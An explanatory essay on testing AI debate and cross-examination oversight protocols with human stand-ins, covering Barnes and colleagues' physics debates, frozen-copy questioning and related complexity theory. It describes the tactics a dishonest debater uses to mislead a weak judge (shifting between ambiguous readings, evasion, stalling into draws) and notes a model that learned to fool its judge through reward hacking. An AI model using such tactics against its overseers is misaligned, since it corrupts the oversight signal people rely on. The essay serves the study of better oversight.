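# Testing AI oversight protocols with human participants when the protocol needs copies, resets or replay

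## Why people have played the part of AI debaters, and what they cannot do

An oversight protocol is a fixed set of rules by which a weaker judge gets correct answers or good behaviour from a more capable system. Researchers design these protocols for AI systems whose work people cannot check directly, such as a proof thousands of pages long. They want to test a protocol before anyone depends on it, but for some years no AI system could argue well enough in ordinary language to take part. They therefore ran human-as-AI experiments, in which people play the role that the protocol gives to an AI system.

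People can stand in well for AI systems in some respects but not at all in others. Because an AI system is software, its operators can copy it, return it to an earlier state, or run it a thousand times on the same question, and some protocols depend on this. Nobody can do these things to a human participant, so an experimenter testing such a protocol on people has to find substitutes for these operations.

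### How debate works

Much of this work concerns debate, the protocol that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins and which loses. The judge in the original proposal is a person, though later researchers have often used a weaker AI model.

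Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge could start without knowing how long passports take, because each debater had a reason to bring up whatever hurt the other. Alice also cannot win by switching to Hawaii halfway through, since a debater who changes the argument concedes.

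The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that is true for human judges has to be tested, and one debate settles very little. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that running a debate once would give no particular reason to believe the answer. The aim is to train a model by rewarding it for winning over many debates, which should lead it to give correct answers.

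The judge knows less than the debaters by design, since a judge who could work out the answer alone would not need a debate. To study what a weak judge could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program H that takes a question q and returns yes or no in polynomial time, which means its running time grows only moderately with the length of the question. On its own, H can settle only the questions it can compute directly, as H(q). With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, where the condition for a yes is that there is some x for which H(q, x) returns yes. With two debaters, the condition becomes "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) returns yes", and each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can lead H to the right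 answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time.

Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes are below one million and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks a half he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Researchers call this repeated narrowing "recursion". Irving and colleagues offer the mathematics only as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and human judges have biases that H lacks.

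### Putting people in the debaters' seats

An experimenter cannot easily find debaters who think better than any human judge, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks instead. In their one formal experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start. When that program could change its false digit during the debate, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

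The debaters in that experiment were a search procedure that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. Irving and colleagues also played three fresh games on each image for each of the nine possible lies. In their more modest version for people, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue in plain English about which it is, and may each reveal one pixel to the judge. Irving and colleagues played this version informally and found that the honest player usually won.

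*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) turned this into a research programme. Irving and Askell wrote that natural-language debate was then well beyond any AI system, but the questions that worried them were whether human judges can follow arguments they could not have produced, and whether debate corrects judges' biases or makes them worse. Waiting for better models would only delay the answers, so they proposed all-human debates. They adapted the "Wizard of Oz" method from human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person operates a system that the user thinks is automatic. In their version, everyone would know that the debaters were people.

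In such an experiment, the researchers assign an honest debater to argue for the correct or better answer and a dishonest debater to argue for the worse one. The researchers must know the right answer to score the judge, and the wrong answer must be plausible.

Irving and Askell worried most that people often lie badly, from lack of practice or inclination. An honest player's win over a poor liar is weak evidence of what would happen with a trained AI. In the photograph game, a judge could ruin the test by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. A player who falsely claims that the picture shows a dog has to invent details, and cannot keep up with a player describing the cat that is actually there. An AI might be able to invent them fast enough.

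In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) carried out the plan on a realistic task. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to argue over hard reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to show.

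Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues to the judge for one answer. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time and gets twice the space per turn, so the judge reads as much as in a debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates the output of one expert system that may be misleading them. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, but the researchers found no difference when GPT-4 played the expert.

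### What people are still for

Language models can now debate, so the original reason for using human debaters no longer applies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems by having one copy write a solution, another attack it, and a weaker model judge. A model trained without the critic learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell during training. The debate-trained model's accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and then mostly held steady.

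People still serve as the judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and 507 people gave judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it. A model cannot replace the human judge in a study of human error, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats as a research problem in its own right. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the ways people corrupt the signal they give to a model.

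Researchers also use people as a standard of comparison for AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved people's attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

There is still a case for using human debaters to play the liar. Carro and colleagues had to require each model to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned side, because they feared that models tuned to be truthful would otherwise converge on one position and express it in different words. A student who argues assigned sides in competitions should need less of this constraint. That is an advantage when a researcher wants to know whether a clever and willing opponent can break a set of rules, though it has to be weighed against Irving and Askell's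 worry about tells.

### What people cannot supply

The table lists the features of software that oversight protocols use and what an experimenter faces when trying to get each one from people.

| Feature | What it is for | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Giving both sides the same ability and knowledge, so that neither wins by being stronger | Impossible; experimenters can only match similar people |
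| Freezing | Keeping a debater as it was at one moment, so that an opponent can ask it later what it meant then | Impossible |
| Resetting | Putting a question, or one part of a large task, to the same participant without memory of the rest | Impossible |
| Exact replay | Running a debate again from the same state with one thing changed, to see what that thing did | Impossible |
| Parallel runs | Collecting many independent answers from one debater, to see how much they vary | Impossible with one person, expensive with many |
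| Machine speed | Writing thousands of arguments and keeping the most persuasive | Expensive |

Several of the things human debaters cannot do are routine in AI training. Kenton and colleagues pick a turn in the debate at random, keep everything before it fixed, and have the model produce several independent responses from that point. They then sample the judge model's verdict eight times and reward each side in proportion to its votes, so a six-to-two split gives one side 0.75 and the other 0.25.

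Resetting matters most to protocols that divide a task into pieces. In factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a close relative of debate, a person breaks a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. A model can do each subtask with no memory of the others, but a person who has done the first will remember it while doing the second.

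More money would let human debaters reproduce only some of the AI features in the table. Length and speed are among them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. At the debaters' pace, one 294-word reply takes between eight and nine minutes, and a thousand take roughly 144 hours. A research group could manage this by hiring more writers or allowing more time, though it would be expensive. Leaving out the AI's length and speed can affect the result. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it dropped from 4.1 points to zero.

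No amount of funding can return a person to an earlier mental state. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate in which they let the debaters take back moves to produce the best possible transcript. The debate took many hours, and taking back a move reset only the transcript. Each debater still remembered the abandoned line of argument and how the opponent had responded. A copy of a model frozen before those moves would have had no record of them. Cross-examination, a protocol that involves questioning frozen copies, depends on the copies having no information about later moves.

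### Comparing two protocols when only one needs the feature

Suppose protocol A lets a debater question a frozen copy of the opponent, and protocol B is the same debate without that right. To run both with people, an experimenter has to replace the frozen copy in A with a proxy, which is a procedure that people can carry out and that should give them the same incentives as the copy would.

Irving and Askell did not expect human experiments to show that a given form of debate finds the truth with some fixed reliability. They hoped for relative results, of the form "A is reliably better than B", which they thought more likely to carry over to advanced AI. The hope is reasonable, but it depends on a condition that is easy to write down. Let a and b be the judge's accuracy under the two protocols with AI debaters, and let d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub> be the accuracy lost in each by using people.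 The experiment then measures

(a − d<sub>A</sub>) − (b − d<sub>B</sub>) = (a − b) − (d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>).

If people are about equally poor substitutes for AI debaters in both protocols, the losses cancel and the ranking stays the same. That is at least plausible for two forms of debate that differ only in the order of speeches. It is much less plausible here, because d<sub>A</sub> includes every failing of the proxy and d<sub>B</sub> includes none. In an invented example, judges would be right 85% of the time under A and 80% under B with AI debaters, but using people lowers accuracy by 12 points in A, where the proxy works poorly, and by 5 in B. The experiment would then show 73% for A and 75% for B, wrongly ranking B higher.

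A proxy can also bias the result in A's favor. It may add a second person or a pause for thought, and either could help the judge for reasons unrelated to frozen copies. A win for A is then as hard to interpret as a loss. The experimenter needs to measure how well the proxy did the frozen copy's job, separately from the debate score.

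## What questioning a frozen copy is meant to achieve

A frozen copy stops a debater from deciding late in a debate what an earlier statement meant. Four researchers at OpenAI, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, came to the idea in the second half of 2019, after simpler forms of debate had failed in their trials with people. Their *Writeup*, from February 2020, describes the failures and the resulting rule.

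### Physics questions and a 90% target

Barnes and colleagues wanted rules that would let a non-expert get correct answers from experts. If a company pays a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy, wrong answers that sound right. The team reasoned that rules that fixed this problem for human experts could also work for training AI systems. If nobody could find such rules for people, training a system with superhuman expertise would probably run into the same problem.

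In their debates, two people who understood the physics argued in front of a judge who did not. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought but little calculation. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, much as Michael and colleagues did later. They settled on physics partly because it involves concepts unfamiliar to the judge, which they thought debate had to be able to handle.

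Good questions were hard to find because attentive judges had to get them wrong often, debaters had to get them right reliably, and no single argument could be decisive. A question about slinkies was difficult to use because videos showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily explain it. Several other questions seemed fine until someone wrote the dishonest argument and found that loose wording gave the "wrong" answer a reasonable case. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described a remedy for loose wording: a "question-definer", who sees neither the debate nor the answer and rules only on what the problem means.

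The original, more conventional plan was for debaters to alternate free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and for many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge the transcripts. The team would compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters, and the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

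After that the team stopped planning statistical comparisons and set a target that judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and they could see much faster whether a set of rules met this target than whether it beat a baseline by a few points. They worked mostly among themselves, and when a debate failed, they isolated the problem and changed the rules. If a set of rules held up, they planned to test it with harder questions and more debates, and perhaps offer a bounty to anyone who could break it.

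### Evasion, and the attempt to end it by narrowing the debate

Debate works only if the honest debater can focus attention on the flaw in the other side's argument. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid this. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges struggled to track which objections had been answered, and in many debates both debaters ended up repeating the most compelling part of their case.

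Barnes told Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that a smarter judge would not solve this problem. Someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters can tell, and the team wanted rules that used that knowledge.

The team also noticed that a debater gained an advantage by choosing how to frame the question. A dishonest debater could break the problem down misleadingly and then make only true claims within that breakdown, which left the honest debater attacking when they should have been explaining. The new rules therefore had both debaters write at the same time, each with an argument to make and one to attack.

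The main remedy for evasion was to make the debate recursive. In each round, each debater states a position and two to four supporting claims in at most 250 characters total. Each then has another 250 characters for objections to the other's argument. A debater who receives an objection can concede or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. When the debate reaches a depth limit, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides the last round, and its winner wins the whole debate. The rules did not specify how to choose among the challenged objections, so the team let the dishonest debater choose, to be cautious.

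When a debate ended because nobody had challenged an objection, Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that any conceded objection would more likely than not have succeeded. They were "pretty sure" that this rule was wrong, because a debater's decision to concede depends on what the judge will infer from it.

### How a debater profits from an ambiguous claim

With recursion in place, ambiguity became the main problem. Debaters could not define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and each new round cut a claim off from the text that had surrounded it. A dishonest debater could take advantage of this with an argument of the following form:

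1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore Y.

X has two readings here: X<sub>1</sub>, which is true but does not imply Y, and X<sub>2</sub>, which implies Y but is false. The dishonest debater claims to have meant X<sub>1</sub> if the honest debater challenges step 1, and X<sub>2</sub> if the challenge is to step 2. Neither reading supports the whole argument, but the judge looks at only one step and finds it sound. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

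The trick came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. But a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and losing the air hardly changes the iceberg's weight. The total volume below the waterline therefore stays nearly the same, with more ice and less air. Whether the argument holds depends on whether "the iceberg" means only the ice or also the air inside it.

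| Reading of "the iceberg's displacement" | Does it increase when the air escapes? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air together | No | Yes |

The dishonest debater used the ice-alone reading to defend the claim that displacement increases, and the ice-and-air reading to defend the claim that the water spills. Barnes and colleagues also found that "displacement" might mean the volume of ice under the waterline or the displacement that the iceberg's weight causes, and that it might include displaced air as well as water.

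The honest debater could try to explain to the judge that the opponent had needed total displacement to rise in the earlier round but was now defending only a claim about the displacement of the ice. This worked only some of the time. The judge also could not rule against anyone who wrote ambiguously, because the honest debater would write ambiguously too in so little space.

If X had only two possible readings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent meant and then decide which step to attack. The trick becomes a serious problem when the debaters cannot define X precisely in the amount of text the judge has time to read. Every clarification then leaves at least two readings open, and the dishonest debater can choose between them after seeing which step the honest debater attacks.

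### The rule

Barnes's first idea was to have debaters write down in advance every claim they might need and use only those. She told Filan that this was hopeless, because an argument can branch in too many directions to list and the opponent would look for a question the list did not cover. She discussed the problem with Christiano, who, as she remembered it, mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and she suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. Nobody then has to write the list, because that earlier version can supply any entry when asked.

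Under the February 2020 rule, a debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. They pick an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and write a question about it of at most 200 characters. The experimenters create a copy of the debater who wrote that passage, as they were just after writing it, and the copy replies in at most 200 characters. The questioner may ask "a moderate number of times" (Barnes and colleagues suggest about ten) and choose which answer to show. The chosen question and answer then go into the transcript in place of an argument, with a record of who answered.

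The account leaves two details for an experimenter to settle. The first is who can be questioned. In their informal outline, Barnes and colleagues mention questioning only the other debater, whereas the full rule allows a question to the author of any earlier passage, who could be the questioner. The second is whether a question replaces an argument. Under the full rule it does, but elsewhere Barnes and colleagues describe the questioning as taking place outside the main debate, and in their example about primes the honest debater asks first and still makes objections afterwards. If questions don't replace arguments, debaters will ask more of them, and the rule will probably look stronger.

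By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler procedure, in which the experimenters save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. They stressed that the copy does not know which part of the argument the later rounds went into. Evan Hubinger had by then taken up the idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which would let a debater question an opponent's earlier version and also examine its inner workings. Human debaters cannot be examined in this way.

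The later paper *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" differently, for a procedure in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single wrong step. That procedure needs no copies, so people could follow it without changes.

### Why the debater must commit or contradict itself

Suppose the dishonest debater has made the argument about the iceberg, and the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. The copy has an incentive to give whichever answer suits the current dispute, but the experimenters saved it before the dispute began, so it cannot tell whether the honest debater means to attack the claim about displacement or the claim about spilling. It can settle on one reading, vary its answers or decline to answer.

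If the copy usually answers "the ice alone", the honest debater shows the judge one such answer and disputes the step from there to the conclusion that water spills. More ice under the waterline does not make water spill when the total displacement is unchanged.

If the copy usually answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the iceberg then includes the air, which escapes instead of sinking.

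If the copy refuses to answer, or says that neither description is right, the honest debater rewords the question to address the complaint. If the copy keeps refusing, the honest debater shows the judge one of the refusals as evidence of evasion. Barnes and colleagues expect the honest debater to win reliably in the other two cases, but in this one they write only that they "hope" the approach works.

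The rule allows a question to be repeated so that a copy gains nothing by varying its answers either. If the copy picks between the two readings by coin toss, asking ten times will produce both answers more than 99% of the time. The honest debater can then show an answer that contradicts what the dishonest debater has said in the main debate. The dishonest debater loses as a result, because the judge must assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and rule against anyone who has clearly lied or misled. However, Michael and colleagues later pointed out that a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has lied.

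The same reasoning applies in the debate about primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater disputes the dishonest debater's claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support that count, the dishonest debater says that there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and two "between 5 and 10".

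If "between" includes 5, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has then counted 5 twice, so three plus two no longer gives the number of primes up to 10. If "between" excludes 5, the two ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime. The honest debater asks the copy to define the phrase using the signs <, > and =. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater now knows to attack the count, and the judge only has to check whether 7 is the only prime in that range. Had the copy included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

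Barnes and colleagues saw further uses for the rule. A debater can ask questions early to establish claims that both sides accept, which the judge can then take as true. A debater can also use the rule to make an opponent take a position. If a dishonest debater's copy refuses to say whether it agrees with a claim, that debater will struggle to rely on the claim later, because the honest debater can show the judge the refusal. In the complexity-theory analogy, questioning copies also enlarges the class of problems that debate can settle.

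Both examples show how the rule works, but neither shows that it needs a frozen copy. In each, a single question removes the ambiguity, and asking the live opponent an ordinary question before the honest debater chose where to attack might have worked as well. The copy matters when there are too many ambiguous points to clear up beforehand, so that the debaters discover which ones count only after the attack has begun. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that they discuss only ambiguity that one question can resolve, and they call their case for the harder kind "hand-wavy". A test of the rule should therefore let debaters ask ordinary clarifying questions in both conditions and use concepts that one question cannot clarify. Otherwise, better results with the rule may show only that asking questions helps.

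### Evasion, stalling and a game without an equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues thought some dishonest strategy might still defeat the rule, and they guessed that it would mix evasion with inconsistency. A debater who never says anything specific gives the opponent nothing to attack or contradict. They reply that nobody can advance an argument without eventually making specific claims. This is plausible for a physics problem with a definite answer, but it depends on the judge noticing that a vague argument has established nothing.

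They also worried about stalling. A dishonest debater who cannot win may still be able to delay or confuse the debate until it ends in a draw, and questioning copies might provide new ways to do this. Barnes told Filan that the team feared forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because debates that always end in draws are useless for training. By December 2020 they had a partial solution, which required debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is regains those points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who keeps steering towards sound claims only loses points. This rule discourages stalling through the choice of topic, but it doesn't directly discourage vague answers under questioning.

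The judge's instructions might keep a system from learning an honest strategy during training, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a mostly dishonest debater little reason to become slightly more honest.

One unusual concern is that the game may have no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides choose, at least one could gain by switching. A dishonest debater wants its copies to agree with one another, since disagreement exposes it. But it also wants the opponent to be unable to predict what they will agree on, since the opponent could use that prediction to decide where to attack.

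Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of one another, teammates lose unless they both play the same move, and teammates cannot coordinate without the other team knowing. If a team always plays rock, its opponents will foresee this and play paper. If each teammate instead picks a move at random, they match in only three of the nine combinations, so the team loses two games in three because its moves differ. It would do better to settle on one move, but then its opponents can predict it again.

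*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a very similar game. A footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before the kick. The shot succeeds only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. Neither player can favour one side in equilibrium, because the other would exploit it. But if both players choose at random, the footballer gains by always shooting to the same side, which prevents a mismatch. The game therefore has no equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues note that it has one if the footballer can coordinate the two choices, by choosing left both times in half of the games and right both times in the other half, though this amounts to giving the footballer a form of memory.

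The comparison suggests that it matters what the copies remember. A debater who privately settled on a reading while writing, and whose copies all remembered it, would be like the footballer with a memory. The rock-paper-scissors example rules this out by assuming that teammates have no secret from their opponents. It is less certain that the full debate game lacks an equilibrium, and Barnes and colleagues write only that they think so. They feared strange or unstable behaviour in training. People who play many such debates might also keep changing tactics in response to one another, and the honest side's win rate would then depend on when the experimenter measured it.

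### The evidence that the rule helped

Barnes and colleagues wrote in February 2020 that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and seemed promising in several practical examples. Neither they nor Barnes and Christiano, writing that December, reported how often judges were right with or without cross-examination, or that their debates had reached the 90% target. Barnes and Christiano listed cross-examination as the solution to ambiguity and said a different problem, arguments too large for either debater to find the flaw, was still unsolved. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that ambiguity was among the problems "we think we just fixed by changing the mechanism".

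This is the opinion of researchers who had watched many debates, and it deserves some weight. They were looking for ways to break their own rules and published the failures they found, and they would probably have dropped a rule that plainly did nothing, as they did free text. But Barnes thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, which she described as "fiddling around" with people who pretended to be models. In at least one of the physics debates, she played both sides.

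No one can separate the effect of this rule from the effects of the other changes, either. Between the early failures and December 2020, the team also introduced simultaneous arguments, recursion, payments and better judges, any of which might have made debates go better. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions correctly on a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The players were also people, so the team observed the effect of a substitute for the frozen copy.

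Later results with free text do not fill the gap. Michael and colleagues returned to free-text debate, and their judges did well without questioning copies, so it can work on some tasks. But quotations from the story gave those judges fixed text to check claims against, which the judge in the iceberg debate did not have.

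## Which property of the copy the protocol depends on

A frozen copy gives the questioner several advantages at once, and a proxy will usually supply only some of them. An experimenter therefore has to know which ones the protocol uses. The theory is useful here, because a proof has to state everything it relies on. The proof sketch that Barnes and colleagues give for their rule relies on four properties:

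- Ignorance of later events: the copy knows nothing of what happened between the moment the experimenters saved it and the moment it receives a question.
- Inability to coordinate: a copy cannot find out what the questioner asked other copies or how they answered.
- Identical knowledge: the two debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows how the other would answer, or how often it would give each answer.
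- Unlimited repetition: the questioner can put the same question to as many fresh copies as the argument requires.

An experiment can easily provide one of these properties without the others. For example, two people who leave the room before the attack begins and then hear the questions together won't know about the attack, but they can still match their answers.

### Arguments too long to write down

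Irving and colleagues showed that perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, which limits a computer's memory but not its time. A machine with moderate memory can run for an enormous number of steps, but its complete state at any moment is short enough for the judge to read. Suppose it runs for 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and Alice claims a false final state. The debaters can halve the run as they halved the range of primes. Alice gives the state at the midpoint, and Bob picks a half that contains an error. If n is 30, the machine takes about a billion steps, and thirty rounds narrow the dispute to a single step.

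Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE. Anyone with enough memory to hold one transcript can work out who wins under perfect play by trying every possible debate, one after another. A debate short enough for the judge to read therefore cannot settle a problem that needs far more memory than its transcript takes up.

Questioning copies raises the limit to NEXP. For problems in this class, every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, but the proof may be exponentially long, so nobody could write it out. Most complexity theorists believe NEXP is larger than PSPACE.

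Barnes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a machine whose state is too large to write down. Alice can describe it only briefly, as X at the start, Y halfway through and Z at the end, and each description fits many exact states. Some exact version of Y follows from X and another leads to Z, but no version does both. This is the ambiguity trick from the iceberg debate in mathematical form. In the first round the start and end states are exact, so Bob can find a bit on which the two versions of the midpoint differ and ask Alice for its value. A round later all three descriptions are vague, and Bob cannot find out which half to attack by asking the live Alice a moderate number of questions.

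Now suppose Bob can question copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate. Suppose also that Alice had a particular value in mind for every bit of every state, and that a copy gives that value more than half the time. Bob can then play as if she had written out the whole enormous table of values. He finds a step where the table breaks the machine's rules and steers the debate there. The step involves only a few bits, so the judge can read them. If Alice states them as they are in her table, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks ten copies for that bit. The chance that all ten fail to give the original value is below one in a thousand, so Bob can almost always show the judge a contradiction.

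This argument uses every property on the list. A copy that knew which step was in dispute would change the bit to suit Alice. A copy that heard ten others being asked for the same bit could guess that the bit was in dispute. Repetition matters because a copy may give the original value only slightly more than half the time.

The protocol also depends on the copy having identical knowledge, which is easier to overlook. Bob has to know Alice's table without reading it, since her midpoint may differ from the true one in only one of exponentially many bits. If he knew only the true computation, he might never find that bit by asking. People cannot match this property closely. For example, two physicists who agree on an answer may still be unable to predict each other's wording or mistakes. A human experiment can therefore keep its stand-ins perfectly ignorant and separate and still give the honest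 side less knowledge than the proof assumes.

Both limits also assume perfect play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that debate covers a smaller class if we drop that assumption and count only problems a person could actually verify. The proofs therefore help identify what a protocol needs, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well people will do under it.

### When a written record is enough

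The results so far allow the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, studied debates in which the honest debater has to finish in a reasonable time, even against a dishonest debater with no such limit. Their Definition 5.2 makes two changes to an ordinary debate to define debate with cross-examination. The debaters and the judge may question "independent, non-communicating copies" of either debater, and the judge may read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. The definition requires that copies cannot coordinate, but it does not specify when the experimenters must have saved them.

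Two of their theorems show what the changes are worth. They use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The step-by-step procedure whose answer the debaters dispute |
| T | The number of steps M takes |
| S | The most memory M uses, and so the length of a full description of its state |
| l | The length of one question that M puts to human judgement |
| log T | How many times one can halve T before reaching 1 (about 20 if T is a million) |
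| O(...) | At most a fixed multiple of the quantity in brackets |

In ordinary debate (Theorem 5.1), the honest debater does O(T log T) work, little more than running M once. The judge does O(S log T) work and consults human judgement O(1) times, a fixed number however long M runs. In debate with cross-examination (Theorem 5.3), the judge's work falls to O(l log T), while the debater's work and the number of consultations stay the same.

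Theorem 5.1 uses the halving protocol. After about log T rounds, the judge checks every state Alice has given. There are about log T states, each of length S, so their total length is about S log T.

Under Theorem 5.3, Alice writes out every step of M at the start. Bob names one step he says is wrong and the earlier entries it depends on, and the judge checks only that step. An ordinary step depends on a few entries, while a step that consults human judgement may depend on l of them. Specifying the location of each entry takes about log T bits, so specifying l locations takes about l log T bits. If Alice is honest, every step passes. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running M himself.

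Suppose M takes a million steps, its state is 10,000 characters long (S), and each question to human judgement is 200 characters long (l). Ignoring constant factors, the judge's work falls from 200,000 units to 4,000. The work always falls by a factor of S/l, so the reduction is large when a problem requires keeping many things in mind but each judgement is short.

In the protocol for Theorem 5.3, all of the saving comes from letting the judge look up one place in a complete record, and nobody questions a copy. Once Alice has written down step 400, she cannot alter it when Bob attacks step 401, so the record fixes her earlier statement as a frozen copy would. Bob can read her answers, so he has no need to predict them or ask twice. People can carry out this protocol without changes.

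This approach covers only arguments short enough to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply to computations that a person could check by reading the entire transcript. They leave open whether an honest debater with limited computing power can also win when no such transcript exists. A human experiment reaches the limit much sooner, because Alice may have only an afternoon to write and Bob has to check every line.

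A record also fixes Alice's words but not their meaning. In the theorem, each entry is a single bit, which has only one reading. The sentence "the iceberg's displacement increases" is as ambiguous on paper as in speech, so an argument in English has to include definitions, which may also contain ambiguous terms. A pilot study could show how serious this problem is. Alice would write her full argument with definitions, Bob would attack it, and someone would count how often the dispute depends on a point the text does not settle. A written record is enough if this rarely happens, but if it happens in most debates, the experiment needs something closer to a copy.

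### When dice are enough

People often disagree about the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse debates in which human judgement is partly random. Their example is a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. At one step, Alice must decide whether a study contains a clear methodological flaw. She states the probability that a person would say it does, perhaps 3/4, and the debate continues with a random answer that is "yes" with that probability and "no" otherwise. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he stops the debate and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

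The protocol uses copies only to make the draw fair. Alice gets a number between 0 and 1 from a copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a copy of Alice. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 0.75, the drawn answer is "yes". If one of the numbers is random and independent of the other, the result is random too, so neither side can rig it alone.

Any fair external source of random numbers could replace the two copies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this replacement in a version of this proof they wrote for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. An experimenter working with people can roll dice in front of everyone. The roll has to come after Alice has stated her probability, or she could choose the probability to get the answer she wants.

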